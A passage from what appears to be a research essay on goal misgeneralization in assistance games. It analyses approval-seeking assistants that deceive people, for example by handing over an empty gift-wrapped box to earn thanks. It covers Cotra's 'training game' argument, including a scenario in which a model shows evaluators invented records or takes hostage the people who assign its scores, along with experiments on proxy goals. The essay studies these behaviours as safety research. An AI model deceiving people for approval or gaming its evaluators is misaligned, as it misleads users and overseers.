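- If the steps went toward three different objects, the best guess is right with probability 0.32, and the assistant again hands over the box.

All three steps agree in about 35% of episodes. Overall, the person thanks this assistant 93% of the time but gets the object they wanted only 34% of the time, down from 83% before the box appeared. This is goal misgeneralization, because the training reward was for the right object, not for thanks. The assistant's skill at inference helps it choose when to deceive. A tester who tried it only on easy cases would conclude that it is honest.

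The example proves that such an assistant is possible, but not that it is likely. A designer who thought of the box could also include it in training, with a true-goal reward of zero for handing it over. The thanks-seeker would then lose reward in about two thirds of the episodes that included a box. If such episodes were very rare, it might still score close to the best possible, like the corner-seeking mouse of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

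### When tasks have only the score in common

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an argument that implies varied training could do harm. She imagined a company that trains one large model on a wide range of difficult tasks, such as writing software, playing games, answering questions and giving business advice. The rewards come from human evaluators and from automatic measures, such as how efficiently the model's code runs. Cotra assumed that this training would make the model a creative planner, and that the company would take only the most obvious safety precautions. She argued that the model would also come to understand that it was being trained and how its evaluators think.

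Evaluators make systematic mistakes, and such a model could predict them. Cotra suggested that if the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, it would have earned more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by being candid. When honesty loses reward in even some situations, the highest-scoring strategy is what Cotra called "playing the training game": working out what will score well and doing that, knowingly going against the designers' intentions where necessary.

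Variety strengthens this pressure because it makes habits less useful. A model that only ever writes one kind of program can do well by following routines that worked before. Across hundreds of unlike tasks, few routines apply everywhere, but every task has a score. Cotra argued that a model does better by working out how to maximize reward in the current episode than by following habits, and that this advantage grows with the share of unfamiliar situations. Suppose, for illustration, that both approaches score 0.9 on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones following habits scores 0.6 and working out how to maximize reward scores 0.9. If 1% of tasks are unfamiliar, the second approach gains 0.003 on average. If half are, it gains 0.15, so training favours it much more strongly.

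Cotra also considered whether more varied feedback could teach a model to be honest. An agent trained only with yellow gems may learn to seek yellow things, and training with gems of many colours would probably correct this. Similarly, if the people giving feedback had many different biases, those biases might cancel out and leave honesty as the behaviour they all rewarded. She doubted this, because a capable model could guess from cues what sort of person was judging it, and because some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. She thought designers might be able to build a narrow set of tasks in which simply being helpful and honest always scored best, but that doing so would be difficult.

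An assistance game with a true-goal reward avoids one of Cotra's main premises, since the assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated person. Cotra accepted that if dishonesty never increased reward during training, an honest model would score as well as one playing the training game. She still thought the training game was the more likely result, but she did not defend that claim in the same essay. For a true-goal reward, her argument therefore shows only that training might fail to weed out score-seeking. Her full argument applies again if designers use approval rewards, or if the assistant finds a fault in the simulator that gives it reward without serving $\theta$.

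Other critics doubt that networks learn to aim at reward at all. Ngo expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and doesn't appear among the text and images that a model acts on during an episode. He points out that people come to care about their children more readily than about their genes. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that a reward function specifies a goal for the network. He sees reward as more like a setting that controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the network has just done. Cotra said that her claim was about behaviour and that she was agnostic about what such a model would ultimately value. A model that valued something else entirely might still pursue high scores in training as a means to it. Ngo expects this kind of instrumental score-seeking to appear eventually, but he doubts that models will value reward for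 its own sake and seek power over the long term to get it.

Ngo's objection is weaker against overseer-pleasing. An assistant can see or hear a person's thanks, but it observes neither the hidden goal $\theta$ nor the recorded reward. If goals closer to what the assistant observes are easier to learn, thanks-seeking should be easier to learn than score-seeking, and perhaps easier than serving the hidden goal. Ngo did not draw this conclusion, and whether networks learn goals in this order is an empirical question.

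Cotra and one of her commenters also disagreed about how strong the pressure toward score-seeking would be. The commenter thought that a model would learn reliable ways of doing what people want before it understood its own training, and that training would be unlikely to replace them because they would keep working afterwards. Cotra replied that in basically every complex task, a model could score slightly higher by being less than fully forthright. That may well be true with approval rewards, but it is false in the four-object game with a true-goal reward, because influencing the human's opinion doesn't change which object is right.

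### Proxies about people

A stronger claim is that a wrong goal learned in an assistance game is more dangerous than one learned from a fixed reward. Unlike a mouse that runs to the corner, an assistant that seeks approval gains from changing what people believe, and its training has taught it to predict people. Byrnes's view that helping an overseer lacks dangerous subgoals doesn't carry over to pleasing her, since one way to please people is to control what they find out. In the extreme case, Cotra argued that once people could no longer follow what a very capable model was doing, it might show them invented records or take hostage the people who assign its scores.

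But approval tends to track what people want, since most things that harm people also displease them once they notice. The commenter who disputed Cotra's account of training pressure argued that hurting people, or making them predictably unhappy, would almost never have earned reward. A model might therefore learn a real aversion to such things early on, and a plan to seize control would have to override much of what it had learned to value. Shah similarly defended imperfect models of humans, suggesting that it may not be easy to get one so wrong that the assistant concludes people don't mind being killed, given how much evidence there is that they do.

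The four-object game can put rough numbers on this trade-off. Suppose the wanted object varies after training and the gift-wrapped box turns up in one room in ten. The thanks-seeker delivers the right object with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.826 + 0.1 \times 0.343 \approx 0.78,$$

while an agent that learned to fetch red under a fixed reward delivers it with probability 0.25. The thanks-seeker is far more useful on average. For the two to be equally bad, each use of the box would have to do the person about eight times as much harm as the right object does good. An empty box is nowhere near that bad, though some deceptions would be.

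The calculation assumes the box turns up by chance. A thanks-seeker that could wrap its own boxes would put one in every room, and the person would then get the right object only 34% of the time. A red-fetcher has no similar reason to create the situations where it fails people. How much worse overseer-pleasing could become therefore depends heavily on how much the assistant can change its surroundings.

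## Which proxies varied training can rule out

Gift-wrapped boxes in some training rooms could stop an assistant from learning to seek thanks, depending on how often the boxes appear and how close training gets to the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this relationship for agents with a fixed reward. Much of their reasoning carries over to assistance games, but their main guarantee is weaker when an agent cannot see the goal it should serve.

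### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

A situation is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lose more than an amount $C$ of the intended reward. Distinguishing situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, the agent's use after training. In non-distinguishing situations, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there gives an agent no reason to abandon the proxy. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one.

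Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it finds one whose average reward is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. They scale rewards so that each episode's total is between 0 and 1. According to their first theorem, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and earns a reward more than $\beta C$ below the best possible there.

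The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing situations it follows the proxy and loses nothing. In distinguishing situations it follows the proxy in a way that loses more than $C$, but it can't lose more than 1, because no episode is worth more than that. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$\alpha \times 1 + (1 - \alpha) \times 0 = \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose 1% of training situations and 90% of deployment situations are distinguishing, $C$ is 0.8, and training stops once the policy scores within 0.02 of the best score. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the 0.02 tolerance, but more than 0.72 in deployment.

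This shows that a misgeneralizing policy can pass, but training may not produce it. By the same arithmetic, the policy loses more than $\alpha C$ in training, so it falls outside the tolerance once $\alpha C$ reaches $\varepsilon$. Designers can therefore help rule it out by making distinguishing situations more common or training closer to the best score.

The earliest evidence on how common training examples that separate the proxy from the goal need to be comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it with the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random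 placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Varied training can rule out a proxy only if the variety breaks the link between the proxy and the intended goal. The original agent trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, which taught it to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was at the end of every level. In a related test, Langosco and colleagues placed the mouse's cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

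A situation that exposes one proxy may not expose another. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the component that estimated reward gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. The agent had thus learned "move right" in one component and something like "be at the wall" in the other, and all of its training levels rewarded both.

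The CoinRun results did not show whether even fewer exceptions would be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares of exceptions from 0.001% to 10% in three simulated worlds, each a maze of 13 by 13 squares. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that still collected every key wasted time.

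The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. With the corner and the keys, it produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. With the dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The misgeneralizing agents did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy effectively in the distinguishing ones, so they were not simply incompetent.

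How large a share is enough therefore depends on the task and on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish experiment, the mouse's input normally contained six copies of the map showing the dish and one of the map showing the cheese. With one copy of each, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. More copies of the dish map made it significantly worse. In an assistance game, the simulated person's thanks might be similarly prominent if they spoke, smiled and nodded after every success.

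Longer training helped a little. With the dish and a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best score. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

### Searching for the exceptions

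The alternative is to look for situations in which the agent does badly and train it on those. For a situation $\ell$, let $V(\pi, \ell)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under the intended goal. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that situation:

$$G(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell).$$

Minimax-regret training aims for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, picks situations where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better in them. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can raise its regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary keeps choosing such mazes until running to the corner is no longer a good strategy.

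Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of situations it meets. The proof assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. The agent can then use the best policy for each situation, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. Since the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and so in any mixture. Conversely, only such policies come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under every possible mixture.

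This guarantee covers only the situations the adversary can choose from. If the adversary can choose only single-floor mazes, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a mouse that reaches a staircase.

In practice, the adversary must find the bad situations and recognize them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two kinds of adversary. One stored levels with high regret and replayed them. The other, called ACCEL, also produced similar levels by slightly editing stored ones. Each used either the exact best score for a level, which the researchers computed by solving the maze, or an estimate, which was the highest score the agent had achieved there.

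| World | Domain randomization | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Every version generalized correctly at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Generalized correctly from about 1% | Generalized correctly at lower shares than domain randomization |
| Keys and chests | Misgeneralized until about 10% | ACCEL succeeded with exact scores but did worse than domain randomization with estimates |

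With exact scores, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tested. Its failure with estimated scores shows how much the method depends on knowing what a good agent could have achieved. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high score there by luck. The estimate of the best possible score was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret small, and the adversary did not choose the levels that would have corrected the agent.

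Each practical version of the adversary also failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold, because an adversary that can only replay levels has to come across a distinguishing one first. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The ability to create new kinds of situations thus mattered more than the designer's initial mixture.

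Choosing the levels with the lowest reward, regardless of what was achievable, did not work. In the corner world, about 80% of the mazes this adversary stored were impossible because the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents learned almost nothing. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better in an impossible maze, so its regret is zero.

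### Shortfalls in the four-object game

The same approach can show which proxies survive in the four-object game. The figures below are calculations for that game, not experimental results. The best assistant earns 0.826 on average, and a proxy can survive training if its shortfall from this score is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For the thanks-seeker, suppose the gift-wrapped box appears in a share $\alpha$ of training rooms and earns no reward. In those rooms the thanks-seeker delivers the right object with probability 0.343, so its shortfall is

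$$\alpha\,(0.826 - 0.343) = 0.483\,\alpha.$$

| Behaviour | Average reward in training | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetch red | 0.250 | 0.576 |
| Follow the person's last step | 0.700 | 0.126 |
| Seek thanks, boxes in 10% of rooms | 0.778 | 0.048 |
| Seek thanks, boxes in 1% of rooms | 0.821 | 0.005 |
| Seek thanks, no boxes | 0.826 | 0 |

A score within 0.05 of the best rules out "always fetch red" and "follow the last step", but it rules out thanks-seeking only if boxes appear in more than about 10% of rooms. For a score within 0.01 of the best, boxes in slightly more than 2% of rooms are enough to rule out thanks-seeking. Without boxes, even a perfect score does not rule it out.

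Varied goals work well against "always fetch red" because the person wants some other object in three quarters of all episodes, which makes distinguishing situations common ($\alpha$ = 0.75). For thanks-seeking, $\alpha$ is the share of episodes in which the action that earns thanks differs from the one that benefits the person. Adding more colours does not increase that share.

A proxy under a fixed reward also loses little in training when exceptions are rare. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training. The thanks-seeker loses about 0.005 when boxes appear in 1% of rooms. By this measure, an assistance game protects no better against thanks-seeking than a fixed reward protects against corner-seeking. The remedy for both is more training cases where the proxy fails, though such cases are probably easier to think of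 for corner-seeking.

Training rules out "always fetch red" even more firmly when the goal is stated openly than when it is hidden. If the assistant learns the wanted colour before it chooses, the best policy earns 1 and "always fetch red" still earns 0.25, a shortfall of 0.75.

Differences in layout could distort a comparison between assistance games and fixed rewards. Suppose researchers trained a mouse with cheese always in the corner, trained an assistant with objects in random places, and found that only the mouse ran to the corner. The random placement would be enough to explain the difference. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly changed what the agent learned, so even a small difference in layout could affect the comparison. A fair test would use the same rooms and object positions for fixed, open and hidden goals, and would include a person in every condition.

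Even frequent exceptions may leave part of a proxy intact. Suppose ten tricks let an assistant win thanks without helping, each available in a separate 1% of training rooms and each causing the same loss as the box. An assistant that fell for all ten would lose 0.048 on average. One that avoided nine of them would lose only 0.005, and training might never remove the last one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw something similar in their mazes, where some agents that mostly generalized well had "blind spots", positions in which they failed to reach the cheese.

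All of this assumes the reward is right in the exceptional cases. With an approval reward, adding boxes would make the problem worse, because each room with a box would reinforce handing it over. In those rooms, the thanks-seeker is thanked about 93% of the time, compared with about 83% for an honest assistant.

### When the assistant cannot see the goal

The guarantee for minimax-regret training relies on an agent that sees its situation and can therefore have zero regret everywhere. An assistant cannot see the person's goal. If it could, it would earn 1 by immediately fetching whichever color the person wants, red or blue. Instead, it has to judge the goal from three unreliable steps, so no policy can always fetch the right color immediately. The best assistant earns 0.826 on average, which leaves an unavoidable average regret of 0.174. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret.

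They extend the theorem to such cases by adding a term. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum comes within $\varepsilon + g$ of the best reward in deployment, where

$$g = \left(\text{smallest possible worst-case regret}\right) - \left(\text{irreducible regret in deployment}\right).$$

In the four-object game with boxes in some rooms, both quantities are 0.174 if everyone's steps are equally informative and all four goals are equally likely in deployment. The gap $g$ is then zero, so the guarantee is as strong as before. A thanks-seeker's regret in rooms with a box is 0.657, far above 0.174, so minimax-regret training would rule it out unless the tolerance were very loose.

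The guarantee weakens if some people are hard to read. Suppose the adversary can also choose people who step in random directions. Nobody could tell what these people want, so the best an assistant can do is guess, with a regret of 0.75. That becomes the smallest possible worst-case regret, and for ordinary people the gap is

$$g = 0.75 - 0.174 = 0.576.$$

The theorem now guarantees only that the assistant will earn about 0.25 with ordinary people, the same as if it ignored them and guessed. Thanks-seeking can also return. If boxes appear only beside people whose steps are informative, the thanks-seeker's regret in those rooms is 0.657, which is below 0.75. Its worst case is therefore no worse than any other assistant's, so it counts as a perfect solution under the minimax-regret rule even though it still hands over empty boxes.

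An adversary that selects for high regret would avoid impossible mazes but keep choosing unreadable people, although the assistant can learn nothing from them. An impossible maze has no regret because no policy can succeed in it, whereas an unreadable person has high regret because some policy would have succeeded by happening to fetch the right colour. Estimating the best score from past results wouldn't help, since a single lucky guess would set the estimate to 1.

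As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest ranking policies first by their worst cases and then by how they do in the remaining situations. In the example, this would favour an honest assistant over the thanks-seeker, because both do equally badly with unreadable people but the honest one does better in rooms with a box. The agent could see everything relevant in all three experimental worlds, so the results do not show how regret-based training would perform in an assistance game.

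The adversary would need to control the simulated people as well as the rooms. If every simulated person showed what they wanted in the same way, even an ideal adversary could not expose an assistant that had learned to serve the habits of simulated people. The search would have to include people who hesitate, change direction or thank the assistant for the wrong thing, and the reward would have to remain correct for all of them.

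### How many different goals are enough

Training on varied goals could also teach an assistant to handle goals that weren't in its training. An assistant can seem to infer goals when it is only choosing from a list it has memorized. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many different tasks a transformer needs in training before it can solve tasks outside such a list.

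Each of their tasks was a hidden set of eight numbers that determined how inputs related to outputs. The network received up to 16 noisy examples from one task and predicted the output for each new input. The researchers trained the network only on a fixed list of tasks and compared it with two ideal predictors. One assumed the task was on the list and used the examples to infer which one it was. The other, ridge regression, allowed for any eight numbers.

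With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the predictor that relied on the list, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward the general method. More examples of each task brought the network closer to the list-based predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples brought it closer to the general method, although relying on the list would still have given a better score in training.

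This qualifies the earlier worry that a well-trained assistant would assume everyone wants one of the objects from its training. An optimal assistant would assume this no matter how many objects there were, but a real network trained on enough of them might not. Four is very few by this standard, but the thresholds come from a prediction problem without people or actions, so they do not indicate how many goals an assistant would need.

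The experiments suggest what might raise or lower the threshold, the number of training tasks a network needs before it stops relying on a list. As the tasks grew from 8 hidden numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and 66,000, a modest increase given how quickly the range of possible tasks expands. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Penalizing large network weights lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. A larger network might therefore need more varied training, although widening the bigger of the two networks made no difference.

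When the list was short, longer training first brought the small network closer to the general method, then moved it away. Longer training helped in the dish experiment because distinguishing levels were rare but present, so the mouse had to handle them to improve its training score. In the small network's case, the new tasks never appeared in training, and the network could improve its score by memorizing the list. More training on the same episodes therefore helps only if those episodes already contain what the agent has to learn.

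Passing the threshold would make both a thanks-seeker and an honest assistant more capable, since bringing someone an unfamiliar object they want usually earns thanks too. Only the rooms with boxes would reveal whether training had produced a thanks-seeker or an honest assistant.

When the variety is introduced may also matter. Training Brown and Young's maze agents on a second goal object did not erase the first goal. The agents still favoured features of their original goal that the new goal lacked, and agents whose training goals had covered more features pursued a wider range of objects. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the new feature less, and reversing the order of the stages could significantly change their preferences. These agents had no person to watch, so they could not learn whose goal to serve. But if assistants are similar, a designer who adds the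 gift-wrapped boxes only late in training may find that a preference for being thanked has already formed and is hard to remove.

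## What agents trained to help a partner have learned

Brown and Young's maze agents had no partner to help. Other researchers have trained agents alongside a partner whose behaviour revealed something the agent needed to know, and then changed the task or the partner. Some of these agents learned to work out what their partner wanted, but at least one learned to follow its partner wherever it went.

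### Reading a partner with two possible goals

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents in a game much like the four-object one. Each game lasted ten steps and took place on a five-by-five grid that held ten objects of two kinds. Whenever either agent picked up an object, both gained a point if it was the right kind and lost a point if it was not. The right kind varied from game to game, and only one agent, the principal, could see which it was. The other agent, the assistant, received no label for the hidden goal and no examples of good assistance, so it could learn to infer the goal only through the shared reward.

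The pairs averaged 4.6 points with arrangements of objects they had not seen in training. A principal trained to work alone averaged 4.0, and pairs in which the assistant could also see the goal averaged 4.9. Assistants without memory never collected anything. With a penalty of 0.4 points for each of the principal's moves, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, and in some games it inferred the goal from the principal staying still.

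Some assistants also learned to look for information. When the agents could see only neighbouring cells, the assistant moved with the principal until the principal's behaviour revealed the goal, then collected objects on its own. In another version, the assistant already knew the goal in half the games, so the principal had less reason to show it without being asked. An assistant that didn't know the goal moved into the principal's view. The principal then went to look at the object and took one step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

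Reward alone can therefore teach an assistant to infer goals, at least when there are only two. But with so few goals, goal inference is hard to distinguish from a simple rule such as "collect whatever the principal walks toward". The two agents also learned together, so they could settle on signals that nobody else would understand. In the version with limited vision, the agents tended to start every game by stepping in the same direction, which varied between training runs.

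Such private conventions worked less well with human partners. Ten people each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, in a version with lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with their original partners. In 12% of the games with a human partner, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. The remaining games averaged 4.7 points, so the failed games must have averaged only about half a point, far less than people scored alone.

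Woodward and colleagues attribute the assistants' failures to misreading, because the assistants had adapted to how their training partners communicated. But competently collecting the wrong fruit also looks like goal misgeneralization. As with the person who lingered beside something they disliked, only a correction that the assistant understood could show whether it had misread the person or learned to serve its artificial partner's habits. The researchers suggest training each assistant with a population of partners, which should make it less dependent on one partner's signals.

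### Helping to build an unknown house

The building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location contains one of ten types of block, including air. The hidden goal is a complete house from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some of these out of training for testing. The shared reward at each step is the reduction in the number of blocks that the players still have to place or remove.

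The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard algorithm, but these assistants drifted toward building little or nothing. The researchers then developed their own algorithm, AssistanceZero. The table shows how assistants trained with each algorithm performed on the test houses, working with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house completed |
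|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

The two best PPO assistants earned reward only for their own actions. This made the training signal less noisy, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". The shared reward is the same whoever places a correct block. When the assistant is rewarded only for its own blocks, each correct block the person places leaves one fewer for the assistant, so it may gain by keeping the person from building. For example, it could wall the person in with blocks that don't belong in the house, losing a point for placing each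 one but getting it back by removing the block later. This would be misspecification, because the reward would favour obstructing the person.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. This kind of search requires the reward for each action and the state that follows, but both are uncertain for an assistant because they depend on the person's goal and actions. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or heads. One proposes actions, another estimates future reward, a third predicts the person's next action, and the fourth, called the goal head, predicts the house by giving a probability for each type of block at each location.

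To evaluate an action, the search averages its reward over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after both players have acted, and $\hat{p}$ is the goal head's prediction. Suppose the goal head gives a probability of 0.7 that an empty location should hold stone. Placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If the probability were 0.4, the expected reward would be $-0.2$, and the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence. The simulation specifies which house the person wants, so the researchers could train the goal head directly on the right answers.

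### What supervision on the goal changed

The PPO and AssistanceZero assistants faced the same hidden goals, but only AssistanceZero became good at helping. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO failed because its reward was very noisy and it had to learn to predict the goal while also learning to act on its predictions. This failure is incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization, but it shows that an agent with an incentive to infer goals may not learn to.

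Adding supervision on the goal wasn't enough either. When the researchers also trained PPO assistants to predict the house, the best built only 2.8% of it. AssistanceZero both learned to predict the goal and used its predictions to plan. The researchers tested versions without memory or with different training for the goal-prediction head, but these tests don't show how much of the improvement came from that head and how much from the search.

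The search also removes part of the inner alignment problem. The designers supply its reward formula $R$, so the network has to estimate the person's goal but doesn't have to learn that this is the goal to serve. This is close to the explicit planning that Shah said would make assistance games more attractive to him. However, the heads that propose actions and estimate future reward could still learn something other than the designers intended. When the researchers turned off the search after training and let the action head choose by itself, the assistant still built 27.3% of the house. Without the search, the assistant no longer uses the designers' formula, so what it pursues depends entirely on what the action head has learned.

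The goal head had its own generalization problem, a tendency to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalized it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller set of tests, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to 18.1% without this penalty, although the margins of error overlapped. An assistant with this fault could learn that it should build what the person wants but still predict that the person wants a house like the last few. Removing the network's memory did much more damage, cutting the assistant's contribution to about zero.

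### New partners and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether an assistant could help someone other than its training partner. They made eight models of human players. Two learned to build houses through reinforcement learning, three imitated recordings of five people playing, and three combined imitation with search. After five minutes of building alone, the reinforcement learning models completed 96% or 97% of a house, and the imitation models completed 13% to 18%. The models that combined imitation with search completed 40% to 44%, close to the 42% that real people managed.

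The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the person's work, and the house was no less complete. The best assistants were trained with the combined models and the worst with the models trained on reward. An assistant that had learned only to respond to its training partner's habits should have failed with most of the other models, so these results are evidence against the crudest version of that proxy. They also show that training with a poor human model makes an assistant less useful to other people.

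The study with real people used an AssistanceZero assistant trained with one of the combined models. Each of the 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. Their average helpfulness rating was 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections.

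The comparison with imitation is weak evidence of how well imitation can work at its best, because the imitation-trained assistant had few examples of helping to learn from. It learned first from 10,000 simulated episodes of a person building, and then from recordings of an experienced player assisting in nine games. It also wasn't trained on a fixed reward. The study supports assistance games as a way to train a useful assistant, but doesn't show whether they reduce goal misgeneralization.

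The helpfulness ratings don't show whether the assistant serves people or just pleases them, because a rating is a form of approval. The number of building actions is better evidence because it depends on progress toward an actual house. But the practice houses and the test houses came from the same collection, so the study didn't test very different kinds of goals. An assistant whose goal was to finish whatever structure the person had started, or to build a typical house that fitted the person's first few blocks, might have done well too.

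A mistake by the person would help distinguish these goals. If someone put a window in the wrong place, an assistant trying to build the intended house would remove it, whereas one trying to continue the person's work might build around it. The shared reward favours removing misplaced blocks, so training may already discourage the goal of continuing the person's work if simulated people make enough such mistakes. Other proxies would need different tests, such as hiding part of the house from the person while the assistant builds it.

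### A partner who leads the wrong way

In a different experiment, changing the partner did expose a proxy goal. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from others in a simulated landscape of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent gained a point for entering its first sphere and for each later one it entered in the right order, and lost a point for each wrong one. The right order was a cycle that the agent could follow in either direction, and it changed between episodes. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

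An expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, in view of the agent. The bot disappeared for parts of the episode, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, but it was also trained to predict the bot's position. It became very good at learning from demonstrations. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, and it could also learn a route from recordings of a human player.

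Shah and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds with five spheres, kept the bot present throughout and averaged the scores over 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. Under the game's rules, 20 visits on such a route would score $1 - 19 = -18$, whereas standing still would score 0. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had enough information to detect the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw a similar failure when the bot showed a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent repeated the route by itself.

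Training had varied the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it disappeared. But every expert was nearly perfect, so following the expert almost always meant visiting the spheres in the right order. In the terms used for the mazes, the share of distinguishing situations was close to zero. The agent could cope with a good deal of random error in the bot's movements, which it had not met in training, but not with a partner that was consistently wrong.

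Greater variety in training also went along with greater reliance on the partner. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and eventually to find the right order by trial and error without the expert. When the researchers gradually enlarged the world during training, the agent never reached this last stage. This was partly by design, because they had set the training program to enlarge the world when the agent was learning well from the expert. Still, the result shows that harder and more varied tasks can make a partner's behaviour a more useful cue without teaching an agent when to distrust it.

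The agent's failure with the anti-expert may not fully fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, or nearly so. The agent couldn't solve the task when the expert was absent from the start, so the failure may partly reflect a missing skill. But it didn't need any skill at exploring to stop following a partner who was leading it to penalties. It also moved through the landscape and copied the anti-expert competently, so "follow the partner" describes its behaviour better than "visit the spheres in the right order".

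The setting resembles an assistance game in that a hidden quantity changes every episode, and the agent has to learn about it from a partner who knows it. But the reward belonged to the agent alone, and the partner had no goal for the agent to serve. Following the anti-expert was a mistake only because the environment, rather than the partner, determined the right order for visiting the spheres. In an assistance game, a person who kept visiting them in an unusual order might want that order, and the assistant might be right to help.

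The closest equivalent in an assistance game is a person whose actions work against their own goal, like the partner walking toward an empty cupboard. An assistant trained only with competent people could learn to follow even a person making this kind of mistake. It might also have less chance to notice the mistake than the sphere-visiting agent did, because the assistant in an assistance game, by definition, gets a history of states and actions but not a running score.

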